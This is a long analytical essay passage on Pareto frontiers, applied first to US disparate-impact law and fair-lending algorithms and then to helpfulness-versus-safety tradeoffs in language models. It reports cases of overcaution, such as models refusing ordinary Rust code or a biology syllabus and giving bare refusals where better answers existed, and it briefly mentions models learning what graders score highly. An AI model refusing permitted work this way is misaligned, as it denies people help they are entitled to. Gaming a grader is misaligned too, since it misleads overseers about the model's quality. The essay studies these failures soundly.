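US discrimination law has a rule that closely resembles the necessity test, and computer scientists have turned it into a calculation. The rule applies to employers, lenders and landlords whose practices look neutral but exclude one group more than another, even unintentionally. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps of a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. The plaintiff first shows that a practice, such as a hiring test, leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal. The plaintiff then wins only by proving that there is a *less discriminatory alternative*, a practice that would serve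 the same goal with a smaller disparity and that the employer could find without undue hardship.

The last step of a US disparate impact case is a necessity test, in which the court checks whether another practice would serve the employer's business goal equally well with a smaller gap between groups. No balancing follows, so if every fairer practice would serve the business even slightly less well, the employer wins, however large the gap. How strictly a court reads "equally effective" therefore matters even more than in Germany.

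### What is left of the rule

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. That September, the agency that enforces Title VII told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, the law firm Dorsey (2025) reports. In December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, which cover recipients of federal funds. The health department did the same in July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

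The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* explains that lenders will face claims only where emails or other documents show intent. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) describes an opinion in which the Justice Department goes further and calls liability for disparate impact alone unconstitutional, partly because such liability may push employers to consider race to avoid claims.

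Agencies can change their regulations but not the statutes. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognized it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. As the lawyers de Kervor and Levine note, the Court has never decided whether the test applies to credit, and under Title VI only agencies could bring such claims. So workers and tenants can still sue, with little federal help, while plaintiffs in credit cases have a much weaker legal basis than they did in 2024.

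### Models that ignore group membership

*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) connected this area of law to the Pareto frontier. The paper is mainly about governments. When a US government classifies people by race, it must show that the policy is *narrowly tailored* to a compelling interest. Ho and Xiang plot machine-learning models by accuracy and fairness. A model off the frontier could become fairer without losing accuracy, so it is "arguably, not the least restrictive means".

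Ho and Xiang add that models which ignore group membership rarely reach the Pareto frontier. Suppose a company predicts how well applicants will write software from the number of elective computer science courses they took. Minority students have taken fewer, partly because they felt alienated in those classes, so the number is a poor measure of their ability. A single formula for everyone then rejects many good minority applicants. A model that includes group membership can give the courses less weight for those applicants, which makes its predictions more accurate and its decisions fairer by many measures. The example uses synthetic data, so it shows how ignoring group membership can do harm but not how much harm it usually does.

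But the law also discourages the models that would reach the frontier. The Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's practice of giving minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale, and Ho and Xiang think most methods for making algorithms fairer amount to a similar adjustment. They suggest relying on government-contracting cases, which allow numerical preferences if there is strong evidence that the government's own discrimination contributed to the disparity. The size of the correction would then depend on the harm it remedies. They concede that this would leave many disparities uncorrected, since few organizations can trace a disparity to their own past conduct.

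### Which rules make up the frontier

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, work out the Pareto frontier for decisions to accept or reject applicants, considering every possible rule, including rules that use group membership. For a wide range of fairness measures, the rules on the frontier apply a cutoff to each person's probability of success, with a separate cutoff for each group.

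Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default. Two groups have 100 applicants each.

| Probability of repaying | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $750 | 70 | 30 |
| 90% | $500 | 10 | 20 |
| 75% | −$250 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | −$1,500 | 0 | 30 |

The next table compares four rules by their profit and by the gap between the two groups' approval rates.

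| Cutoff for group 1 | Cutoff for group 2 | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Gap | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 50 | 30 | $90,000 |
| 70% | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 | $80,000 |
| 80% | 70% | 80 | 70 | 10 | $85,000 |
| 92% | 70% | 70 | 70 | 0 | $80,000 |

If the lender must treat people in the same group with the same probability alike, the frontier contains three rules: a cutoff of 80% for both groups, separate cutoffs of 80% and 70%, and separate cutoffs of 92% and 70%. A 70% cutoff for everyone is not on the frontier, since both rules with separate cutoffs have a smaller gap and earn at least as much.

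Suppose the lender uses the 70% cutoff and a rejected applicant from group 2 sues. No other single cutoff helps her case. A cutoff of 80% earns more but leaves the same gap, 92% widens the gap to 40 points, and approving everyone cuts the profit to $35,000. Her case depends on whether separate cutoffs for each group count as an available alternative. Ho and Xiang write that setting different cutoffs by race would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If so, a court has to compare the lender's rule with the frontier of *lawful* rules, on which the 80% cutoff is the most profitable.

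A ban on separate cutoffs would be hard to enforce. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a training method produced group-specific cutoffs without access to group membership. They also find that, under some fairness measures, the frontier includes rules that prefer people who are less likely to succeed. If fairness means that approved borrowers in both groups repay equally often, a lender can equalize the repayment rates by rejecting the safest applicants in one group. Few people would defend such a rule, even if it is on the frontier.

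This result gives courts a useful benchmark, because the frontier doesn't depend on how anyone built the model. Calculating it requires the distribution of success probabilities in each group, the decision maker's payoffs and a fairness measure. But estimating those probabilities accurately is most of a lender's work, and a real model may not be able to reach the frontier.

### Measuring a model's distance from the frontier

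A plaintiff usually can't build a rival to a large commercial model. She lacks the computing power and the data, and the developer may refuse access to both model and data as trade secrets. Cen and colleagues therefore propose that she prove an alternative exists without producing it. Let L(x) be a model's loss, a penalty that grows as its predictions get worse, and let Δ(x) be the difference between the average scores it gives the two groups. A model m is at least δ away from the frontier if some model x of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, has

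L(x) ≤ L(m) and Δ(x) < Δ(m) − δ.

This is strict necessity with a margin, like the one Justice Goldberg required. The distance from m to the frontier is also relevant to hardship, because more data and larger models improve the frontier. If m is far from it, the company could probably have found a fairer model with a fraction of the resources it spent on m.

The plaintiff estimates the frontier from small models. The company gives her test data, a small sample of its training data, the size of its model and the amount of data it used. She then takes these steps:

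1. She trains several small models to minimize the loss plus a penalty on the gap, with a different weight on the penalty each time.
2. She plots each model's loss and gap on the test data and joins the best points into a curve.
3. She fits a formula with seven constants to the curve, which takes as few as seven models.
4. She puts the size of the company's model and its amount of data into the formula, which shifts the whole curve toward lower loss without changing its shape.

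The first step uses a weighted sum, which misses options on non-convex parts of the frontier. This does little harm here, because the plaintiff can average the scores of two models. The averaged scores have a loss and a gap no larger than the corresponding averages for the two models, but producing them requires both models.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data for 10,000 people, each described by 20 numbers. They varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. The predicted curves had roughly the right shape and moved as expected when the models grew. But they don't quantify the error, and they call the fit imperfect and say that many sets of constants fit the same points. This is a serious weakness because the method extrapolates, and curves that fit equally well for small models can differ for large ones.

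Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because the best models a plaintiff trains are never better than the true frontier and the formula gives an upper bound on the loss. That is reassuring as long as she fits the curve closely to her models. But they also suggest choosing a curve that lies entirely below her points, because no model can beat the true frontier. She would then be accusing the company of missing models better than any she has trained. They don't know whether courts would accept such evidence, but hope it could at least support a request for access to the company's model. The evidence seems strong enough for that, but too weak to decide a case until somebody has tested the method on real data.

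### Alternatives that fail on new applicants

Even a plaintiff who produces a model may not have found a real alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose she has the records the lender used to build its model and the records of people who applied later. She proposes approving every past applicant who repaid and every later applicant. Her rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap in approval rates between groups on the new ones, but it is useless for deciding who should get a loan next year.

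The later records can't show that the rule is inaccurate, because loans take years to repay and the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on new applicants. This is partly a matter of judgment. Suppose a lender with little data used a simple formula, and the plaintiff offers a complex neural network that does better on the same data. The network may do better only because it memorized those data.

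Suppose a lender picks at random between two models that look equally good, and later records show that the other model would have been fairer. If the court wants to reduce future discrimination, it should use all the records. But when it decides whether the lender did wrong, it should consider only what the lender could have known, just as German judges assess suitability by what parliament could reasonably believe when it acted.

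Laufer and colleagues also tested a simple search. They retrained models on random samples of the data or with different random settings, drew 100 models at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested it on another set. On the Adult data, which record people's incomes, the chosen model had a smaller gap than the average model for every method they tried. For decision trees, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points. One kind of search with random forests, which combine many decision trees, reduced the gap by about 1 point and made the predictions more useful. For logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, the gap shrank by 1.7 points, but the predictions became significantly less useful.

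The gains largely disappeared on German Credit, a much smaller dataset where the initial gap was already tiny. None of the reductions was statistically significant, and the chosen model was the fairest of the 100 only about 1 percent of the time, no better than picking one at random. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues reasonably advise against punishing companies for this.

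### How much search is enough

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 article by Black, Koepke and colleagues, argues that when an algorithm has a disparate impact, an equally accurate but fairer one almost always exists, though developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. The article therefore proposes that the law require companies that use predictive models for housing, jobs or credit to search for one. This gives the task to the party that has the data, much as Bilchitz wants governments to produce the evidence they know best in constitutional cases.

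Companies object that such a search could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard, in general, to determine whether any fairer and equally useful rule exists, even for a company that knows everything about the population. But they prove that such a company could efficiently get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory rule. If plaintiffs must show an improvement of at least some minimum size, then once a company has come within that margin, no further search could find a large enough improvement.

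Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) calculate when a company may stop searching in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. If training another model costs c and reducing disparity by one unit is worth b, the company should stop once the expected reduction from the next model is at most c/b. The company doesn't know how good the next model will be, but it can use the models trained so far to calculate an upper bound on the expected gain that holds with high probability. On credit and housing data, each new model after about 60 brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were already tiny after fewer than 10.

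Somebody has to set b, and a company that values fairness at almost nothing can stop after one model. US law has been inconsistent about how much extra cost a company must accept for a less discriminatory model. Hays and colleagues quote a 2020 statement by the housing department that companies need not bear "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, and a 2023 statement that some extra cost does not rule an alternative out. A certificate also covers only the kind of search the company performed. If a lender keeps retraining a model on badly chosen data, the method may correctly show that more retraining is pointless, even though the lender ought to change the data.

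The timing of the company's search may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated by discarding a firefighters' promotion test after seeing that no Black firefighters would be promoted. But Ho and Xiang point out that the Court did not fault the designer's efforts to reduce bias before anyone took the test. A lender that compares models before using any probably faces less legal risk than one that replaces a model after seeing who got loans.

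### An explicit exchange rate

Strict equality of performance protects a company whose model is slightly more accurate than a much fairer one. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Consider the Alternatives*, address this by stating how much accuracy fairness is worth. They introduce a number γ (gamma), which says how many units of fairness one unit of accuracy is worth. In a simplified version using the symbols of the necessity test, an option x disqualifies a measure m when

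r(x) − r(m) > γ · max{a(m) − a(x), 0}.

The left side is the gain in fairness, and the right side is the loss of performance converted into units of fairness. If γ is infinite, any loss of performance is enough to keep m, so the test is strict necessity. If γ is 0, any fairer option rules out m, so only the fairest remains.

For the lender who uses an 80% cutoff for everyone, lowering group 2's cutoff to 70% narrows the gap by 20 points and costs $5,000, or 4 points per $1,000. Also raising group 1's cutoff to 92% closes the remaining 10 points for another $5,000, or 2 points per $1,000. If a court decides that $1,000 of profit is worth 3 points, the single cutoff fails and the other two rules pass.

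The test takes account of how much the alternative gains, which a fixed tolerance does not. In the invented city, the exemption for well-run bars (G) disqualifies early closing throughout the violent streets (C) whenever γ is below 10. If G left only 0.1 points more freedom than C, it would disqualify C only when γ was below 0.5. The test also keeps small concessions from adding up unnoticed. If y disqualifies x and x disqualifies m, adding the two inequalities shows that y also disqualifies m, so a series of concessions has to be worthwhile at the same rate as a single one.

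The exchange rate γ also acts as a weight. Let W be the option with the highest γ · a(x) + r(x). No option can disqualify W, because it would need a higher total, and W disqualifies every option that performs better but has a lower total. Choosing the best-performing option that remains is therefore the same as maximizing a weighted sum. A judge who applies this test is balancing and must specify the exchange rate.

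Rothblum and Yona's full test differs from a weighted sum because its result depends on which group a model disadvantages. Suppose two models are equally accurate and one favors men as much as the other favors women. Neither is better if only the size of the gap counts. Under their test, each disqualifies the other, since women can object to the first model and men to the second. The test is equivalent to a weighted sum only if the same group is worse off under every option.

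They also try to choose units so that γ means the same thing in every case and the most accurate possible predictor survives whenever γ is at least 1. This works for squared error, a common measure of accuracy, but they show that no reasonable scale achieves it when accuracy is measured by counting mistakes. So a court could not set γ once and apply it to every algorithm.

### Choosing the measure of fairness

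Every calculation so far depends on how one measures the gap. Caro and Nelson (2024) point out that equal approval rates are only one of many ideas of fairness, and that others may be just as compelling but incompatible with it. One could instead compare what share of the people who *would repay* get a loan in each group.

The lender's rule with cutoffs of 80% and 70% approves about 83 percent of the reliable borrowers in group 1 and 80 percent of those in group 2. With cutoffs of 92% and 70%, the shares are 73 and 80 percent. By this measure, the first rule has the smaller gap, 3 points instead of 7, and it earns $5,000 more, so it dominates the second. When the measure is the overall approval rate, both rules are on the frontier. A lender who adopted the second rule to equalize approval rates could therefore lose a case if a plaintiff from group 1 persuaded the court to compare approval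 rates among reliable borrowers instead.

Cen and colleagues expect courts to use approval rates, which have a long history in US law and don't require knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. These are good practical reasons, but they don't show which measure is fairer.

Once a court has settled the measure, the data and the kinds of rule a lender may use, a computation can provide good evidence that a model discriminates needlessly. The lender with the 70% cutoff would lose its case if separate cutoffs were lawful, and nobody would have to decide how much profit equal approval rates are worth. But the computation doesn't determine which of the three rules on the frontier to use. The existing test leaves that choice to the lender, which can keep the single 80% cutoff and the 30-point gap because both fairer rules would reduce its profit.

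## Value tradeoffs in language models

Companies that train chatbots want them to be helpful and to avoid causing harm, but these goals sometimes conflict. A model that answers every question will tell some people how to build a weapon, while one that refuses whenever a topic sounds dangerous will turn away chemistry students. During training, the Pareto filter can compare models, which developers score by their average results over many requests. Once a model is in use, the filter can compare possible answers to a single request.

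In a proportionality test for language models, preventing harm is the aim, and the user's interest in a useful answer takes the place of the right.

| | During training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Models the developer could train | Possible answers to one request |
| Baseline | The model without safety training | A full answer |
| Suitability fails if | Safety training makes the model less helpful and no safer | Holding back information prevents no harm |
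| Necessity fails if | Another attainable model is at least as safe and more helpful | Another answer is at least as safe and more helpful |

A company that declines to answer a question is not limiting a constitutional right, so only the structure of the tests carries over.

### Producing a frontier of models

The most direct way to produce a frontier is to train one model for each weighting. Developers use separate reward models to grade answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, train the language model to raise a weighted sum of the grades, and repeat the training with other weights. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most methods for training on several goals reduce the grades to a single number in some way. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that training and storing a separate copy of a large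 model for every weighting is too expensive.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper method. They trained one copy of a model for each goal and then averaged the copies' parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. With two copies θ₁ and θ₂, the mixed model is

θ(λ) = λ · θ₁ + (1 − λ) · θ₂,

and anyone can choose λ afterwards without further training. Averaging two neural networks usually produces nonsense. It works here because both copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it, and it fails for networks trained from scratch. On two summarization tasks, the averaged models came about as close to the ideal point as models trained separately for each weighting. They were slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts.

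A third method trains a single model that receives the weights as an input. Lee and colleagues put them in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Choosing which weights to train on is difficult. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the frontier collapsed for humor and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting the training toward the weights the model currently handles worst. It took 8.95 hours of GPU time, about a tenth of what one model per weighting required, and produced the best frontier on most of their tasks.

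Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, combine mixing with conditioning. They add a small set of parameters to the model for each goal and mix these sets in proportion to the goals' weights, both during and after training. One training run with 32,000 sample answers covers every weighting, whereas training five separate models takes 160,000 and covers five weightings.

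On Qwen3.5-9B, the paper's method scored 5.501 for helpfulness and 8.622 for harmlessness when helpfulness was weighted 0.4 and harmlessness 0.6. No rival method scored above 5.439 for helpfulness or 8.488 for harmlessness at any weighting. This one setting therefore beats every setting of every rival on both values, so the rival models fail the necessity stage of the proportionality test. But on Olmo 3 7B, a rival that switches between separately trained parts covered more of the possible tradeoffs.

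Tradeoffs can still be large after dominated settings are removed. Karouzos and Aletras also asked models to solve math problems while following instructions about format, length or wording. On the largest model, moving all the weight from the instructions to the math raised the share of correct answers from 47 to 95 percent and lowered compliance with the instructions from 98 to 75 percent. None of the eleven settings they tested dominated another.

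These frontiers depend on the training method. Rame and colleagues note that the true frontier is unknown, because a better algorithm, better data or a better starting model could improve every goal at once. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) applied the same method to two starting models, steering each between recognizing requests that should be answered and recognizing those that should be refused. Both models produced a frontier, but only the stronger one, Qwen3-4B, had settings that scored highly on both tasks. A developer's claim that more safety would reduce helpfulness may therefore be true of its current methods but not of next year's. Because the necessity test depends on which alternatives are available, a model that passes it today can fail it later.

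### Reaching the dented parts

Weighted sums miss options on the dented parts of a frontier, such as early closing in the violent streets, and developers have begun to look for scores that do not. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a method for training language models to solve problems with few calls to tools such as a calculator or a search engine. The method adjusts the weights during training and then ranks a group of attempts by dominance. Attempts that no other attempt dominates rank above the rest, and training reinforces the better-ranked attempts.

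In robotics, *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) reports reaching points that weighted sums cannot. The method smooths the Chebyshev score, which otherwise makes training unstable, and adjusts the amount of smoothing according to how much the goals conflict. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several non-linear scores that should have worked in theory all made a standard training algorithm perform worse. These training problems explain why weighted sums remain popular even though they cannot reach some points.

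The blind spot matters less for average results than for single answers, because a company can send each request at random to one of two models, just as the city could impose the curfew on some nights and milder measures on others. But each user gets one answer and may reasonably dislike a random choice between a reckless model and an overly cautious one.

### From average scores to single answers

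If a model gives a dominated answer to even one request, replacing it with an answer that dominates it improves the model's average on at least one goal and worsens it on none. A model on the frontier of all conceivable models therefore never gives a dominated answer. But avoiding dominated answers does not guarantee that a model is on the frontier.

| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Harm avoided |
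|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry homework | Full | 9 | 9 |
| Chemistry homework | Guarded | 3 | 10 |
| Setting off fireworks | Full | 9 | 2 |
| Setting off fireworks | Guarded | 6 | 10 |

Suppose a model can answer a homework request and a fireworks request in an open or a guarded way. For each request, neither answer dominates the other. A model that is guarded about homework and open about fireworks averages 6 for helpfulness and 6 for harm avoided. A model that does the opposite averages 7.5 and 9.5, so it dominates the first. The first model gives up 6 points of helpfulness to avoid 1 point of harm on the homework request, but does not give up 3 points to avoid 8 on the fireworks request. Checking one answer at a time cannot detect this mistake, because each answer is defensible by itself.

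Averages can also hide dominated answers. Karouzos and Aletras show their Qwen3.5-9B model's answers at three settings to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. Across the full set of test requests, only one of the eleven settings was dominated.

| Weight on helpfulness | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declines and offers ethical marketing strategies | 4.7 | 10.6 |
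| 0.5 | Explains false urgency and warns that fake countdown timers are deceptive | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | Describes the use of high "original" prices, with an ethical caveat | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The balanced setting produced the worst compromise, since the answer at full weight on helpfulness scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is only one request, but if the scores are right, it shows that a user who asks for balance may get an answer that nobody should prefer. A reader might doubt the scores, because the balanced answer received the lowest grade for harmlessness despite its clear warning.

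### Refusals that fail the necessity test

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a request for technical details on igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered fully when the wording was neutral, but refused in one sentence when the wording sounded slightly more like a plan, although the information requested was the same. OpenAI had trained o3 to either comply or refuse based on a request's apparent intent, so it had no middle course.

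Suppose we score five possible answers to such a request from 0 to 10. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Harm avoided | Helpfulness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 3 | 10 | none |
| General explanation without figures | 8 | 6 | none |
| Refusal that names the safety standards and suggests a licensed professional | 10 | 4 | none |
| Warning about the dangers of fire | 10 | 1 | the refusal with standards |
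| Bare refusal | 10 | 0 | the warning and the refusal with standards |

The bare refusal fails the necessity test because pointing to the safety standards is just as safe and more useful. The general explanation can't rule out the bare refusal at this step because it is less safe than the refusal. A parent, a fireworks technician and a company's lawyer may value safety very differently, but they can all agree to drop the bare refusal and the warning, though they will still disagree about the other three answers.

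A refusal can also be unsuitable. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that some models refused to write code with the "unsafe" feature of the programming language Rust. Programmers use this feature routinely, and its name has nothing to do with security attacks, so the refusal protected nobody. Another model, Claude 4 Opus, refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology. If this refusal might slightly delay a would-be terrorist, as one could argue, it passes the suitability test. But it probably fails the necessity test, because providing a textbook list would be no more dangerous than refusing.

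A bare refusal that is dominated on two values may not be dominated once a third is counted. When a user asked for a viral meme to attract teenagers to vaping, some models refused and others produced a meme about quitting. Zhang and colleagues remark that a user with bad intentions would want neither, which makes the direct refusal more efficient. If the reader's time counts as a value, a long refusal full of unwanted advice does not dominate a short one.

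*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and steers the refusal toward explanations and constructive alternatives, which closely matches the strict necessity test. OpenAI went further and changed which requests a model refuses.

### Training for safe completions

OpenAI's method, which it used for GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the request. Training first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. The model then practices, and each answer i earns the reward

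rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ,

where hᵢ is its helpfulness and sᵢ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy makes sᵢ zero, and a borderline violation gets a value in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal.

Multiplying helpfulness and safety scores can rank answers differently from adding them. With equal weights, a weighted sum gives 0.5 to both a safe but useless refusal and a perfectly helpful but dangerous answer, while the product gives both 0. The product can also favor an answer that no weighted sum would choose. For example, among three answers with helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.2, 1), the second has the highest product, but every weighted sum ranks one of the others higher.

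Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximizing helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". That is the constraint method, with a minimum level of safety. But the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, which does not enforce a minimum. A borderline violation that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety earns 0.54, more than a perfectly safe answer that scores 0.5 for helpfulness. OpenAI's method therefore removes needless refusals and also weighs safety against helpfulness, at an exchange rate that the multiplication sets implicitly.

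Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, though these differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the requests into benign, malicious and *dual-use* (ambiguous requests whose answers could serve good or bad ends). It then judged whether each answer was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

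In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on other requests. Helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use requests and by more than one point for malicious ones, where the model gave explanations and alternatives instead of bare refusals. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on every kind of request.

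Three to five human reviewers also compared the answers to each of 2,000 requests about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names.

| Comparison | Share of safe answers | Share of comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled: safe completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

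On these averages, the model with the new training dominates its twin, which is good evidence that many of the old refusals were unnecessary. The evidence is weaker for particular kinds of request, because safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behavior in the controlled comparison. If each kind of request counts separately, neither model dominates. Yuan and colleagues answer that the additional failures were probably less harmful, which is plausible because the new models' unsafe answers were generally milder. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But accepting more frequent failures because each is less serious requires weighing frequency against severity.

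OpenAI also changed its definition of safety. Under the old policy, a model refused any request that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing. The new policy prohibits answers that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, but allows a general overview of how car thieves operate. Such an overview used to violate the policy and now counts as fully safe, so refusing is no longer necessary. As with laws, how a developer describes the aim largely determines which alternatives show that a restriction is unnecessary. The new description seems better because it refers to the harm itself rather than to a type of question.

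The policy makes one exception. If a user announces that he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse politely, even if he wants only general information that the policy otherwise allows. If only the danger of the text and its usefulness count, this refusal is dominated. OpenAI can defend it by saying that the announcement makes even general information more dangerous, or that nobody should help a person who has just declared such a plan. The second defense adds a third value.

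### Conflicts between written principles

Zhang and colleagues tested the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, then the only detailed public document on how a developer's models should behave, by looking for requests that bring values into conflict. They started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in the answers of Anthropic's Claude models and drew 150,000 random pairs from it. For each pair, they had three language models write a request that would force a choice between the two values. They then added versions in which the user leans strongly toward one side. After removing failures, they had more than 410,000 requests.

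Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model call wrote a scale for each of the two values in a request, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favors it, and scored the answers. The disagreement on a request is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve models' scores. Of 300,000 distinct requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

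The researchers deliberately wrote difficult requests, so these figures do not describe ordinary conversations. They also do not show that each request contains a real tradeoff. Suppose six of the twelve answers score 5 on both values, while the other six score 2 on the first value and 5 on the second. The standard deviation for the first value is 1.5, which meets the researchers' threshold for high disagreement, but the values do not conflict because the first six answers dominate the rest. If the first six answers instead scored 5 on the first value and 2 on the second, and the other six scored the reverse, the standard deviation would still be 1.5, but the tradeoff would be real. Applying the Pareto filter to the pairs of scores would distinguish these cases without new data.

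Zhang and colleagues describe a user in danger who wants to build a weapon for self-defense from household items. All the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The bare refusals look dominated by the refusals that came with suggestions. In another example, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs. A punchy paragraph about likely savings serves both the user and the company better than a refusal, but it does not dominate the false guarantee, which follows the instructions more closely. Ruling out the refusal therefore still leaves a choice between obeying the user and protecting the company.

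Three language models judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five passed on 76 percent of a random sample of requests, but on only 18 percent of the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. All five failed on 1.1 percent of the random sample and 5.1 percent of the high-disagreement requests. Zhang and colleagues trace many of the failures to contradictions in the Model Spec. For example, models should assume that users have good intentions but also restrict dangerous information, and these instructions can conflict when a request has a possible legitimate use.

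In Alexy's distinction between rules and principles, two rules that demand incompatible things contradict each other, and somebody has to add an exception. Two principles can compete without contradiction because each requires only as much as circumstances allow. For example, a model can give a general explanation that leaves out dangerous figures, which treats the user as probably honest and still respects the restriction on hazardous information. If a specification's provisions are meant as principles, conflicts between them are not a defect, but the specification needs instructions for handling them. The simplest is to look for an answer that serves both principles before deciding which should yield.

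A judge who only marks answers as compliant or not will miss needless losses. In the self-defense example, all the refusals passed, whether or not they offered alternatives, and Zhang and colleagues criticize the document for lacking the detail to tell them apart. A necessity requirement would distinguish them without ranking safety and helpfulness. Some developers already train this way. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring answers that both comply with its policy and are more helpful.

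### Scores that are wrong or missing

The filter's reliability depends on the scores it uses. The three judges in the study of the Model Spec agreed with one another between 68 and 77 percent of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48 percent of the answers, and OpenAI's o3 to 36 percent. One judge accepted a homeschooling curriculum that left out evolution because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because the omission was misleading. Since judges can disagree about whether an answer is even acceptable, a small difference in score is poor evidence that one answer dominates another.

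Researchers often use reward models instead of people to evaluate language models. *One Model for All* (2026) does this and concedes that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. The practice is riskier if developers train a model on the same kind of score they use to test it, since the model may have learned what the grader scores highly. The OpenAI results are more convincing than most because human reviewers, using their own standards of safety, broadly confirmed the automated grades.

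Listing every option is also harder for a model than for the council, which had eight, because a model could write an astronomical number of different answers to one request. Nobody can show that an answer is on the frontier, but a developer can generate several, score them and drop the dominated ones. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes a model trained on the assumption that somebody will pick the best of four answers. With one answer per request, it did no better than an ordinarily trained model. When a program chose among several, its frontier was better because its more varied answers gave the program more to choose from.

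Omitting a value from a Pareto filter is worse than scoring it inaccurately. Suppose developers grade answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, but not for candor about doubt. Two answers about a drug's side effects get the same grade for harmlessness. One admits that the evidence is thin. The other leaves this out, reads better and gets a slightly higher grade for helpfulness. The second answer dominates the first, so the filter discards the answer that a careful doctor would prefer. If developers also graded candor, both answers would be on the Pareto frontier.

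Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze such omissions mathematically. In their model, resources are limited and a person cares about L features of the world, but the goal she gives a machine covers only J < L of them. They establish the conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete goal indefinitely makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. Intuitively, the machine keeps taking resources from the features its goal omits, because doing so doesn't lower its score.

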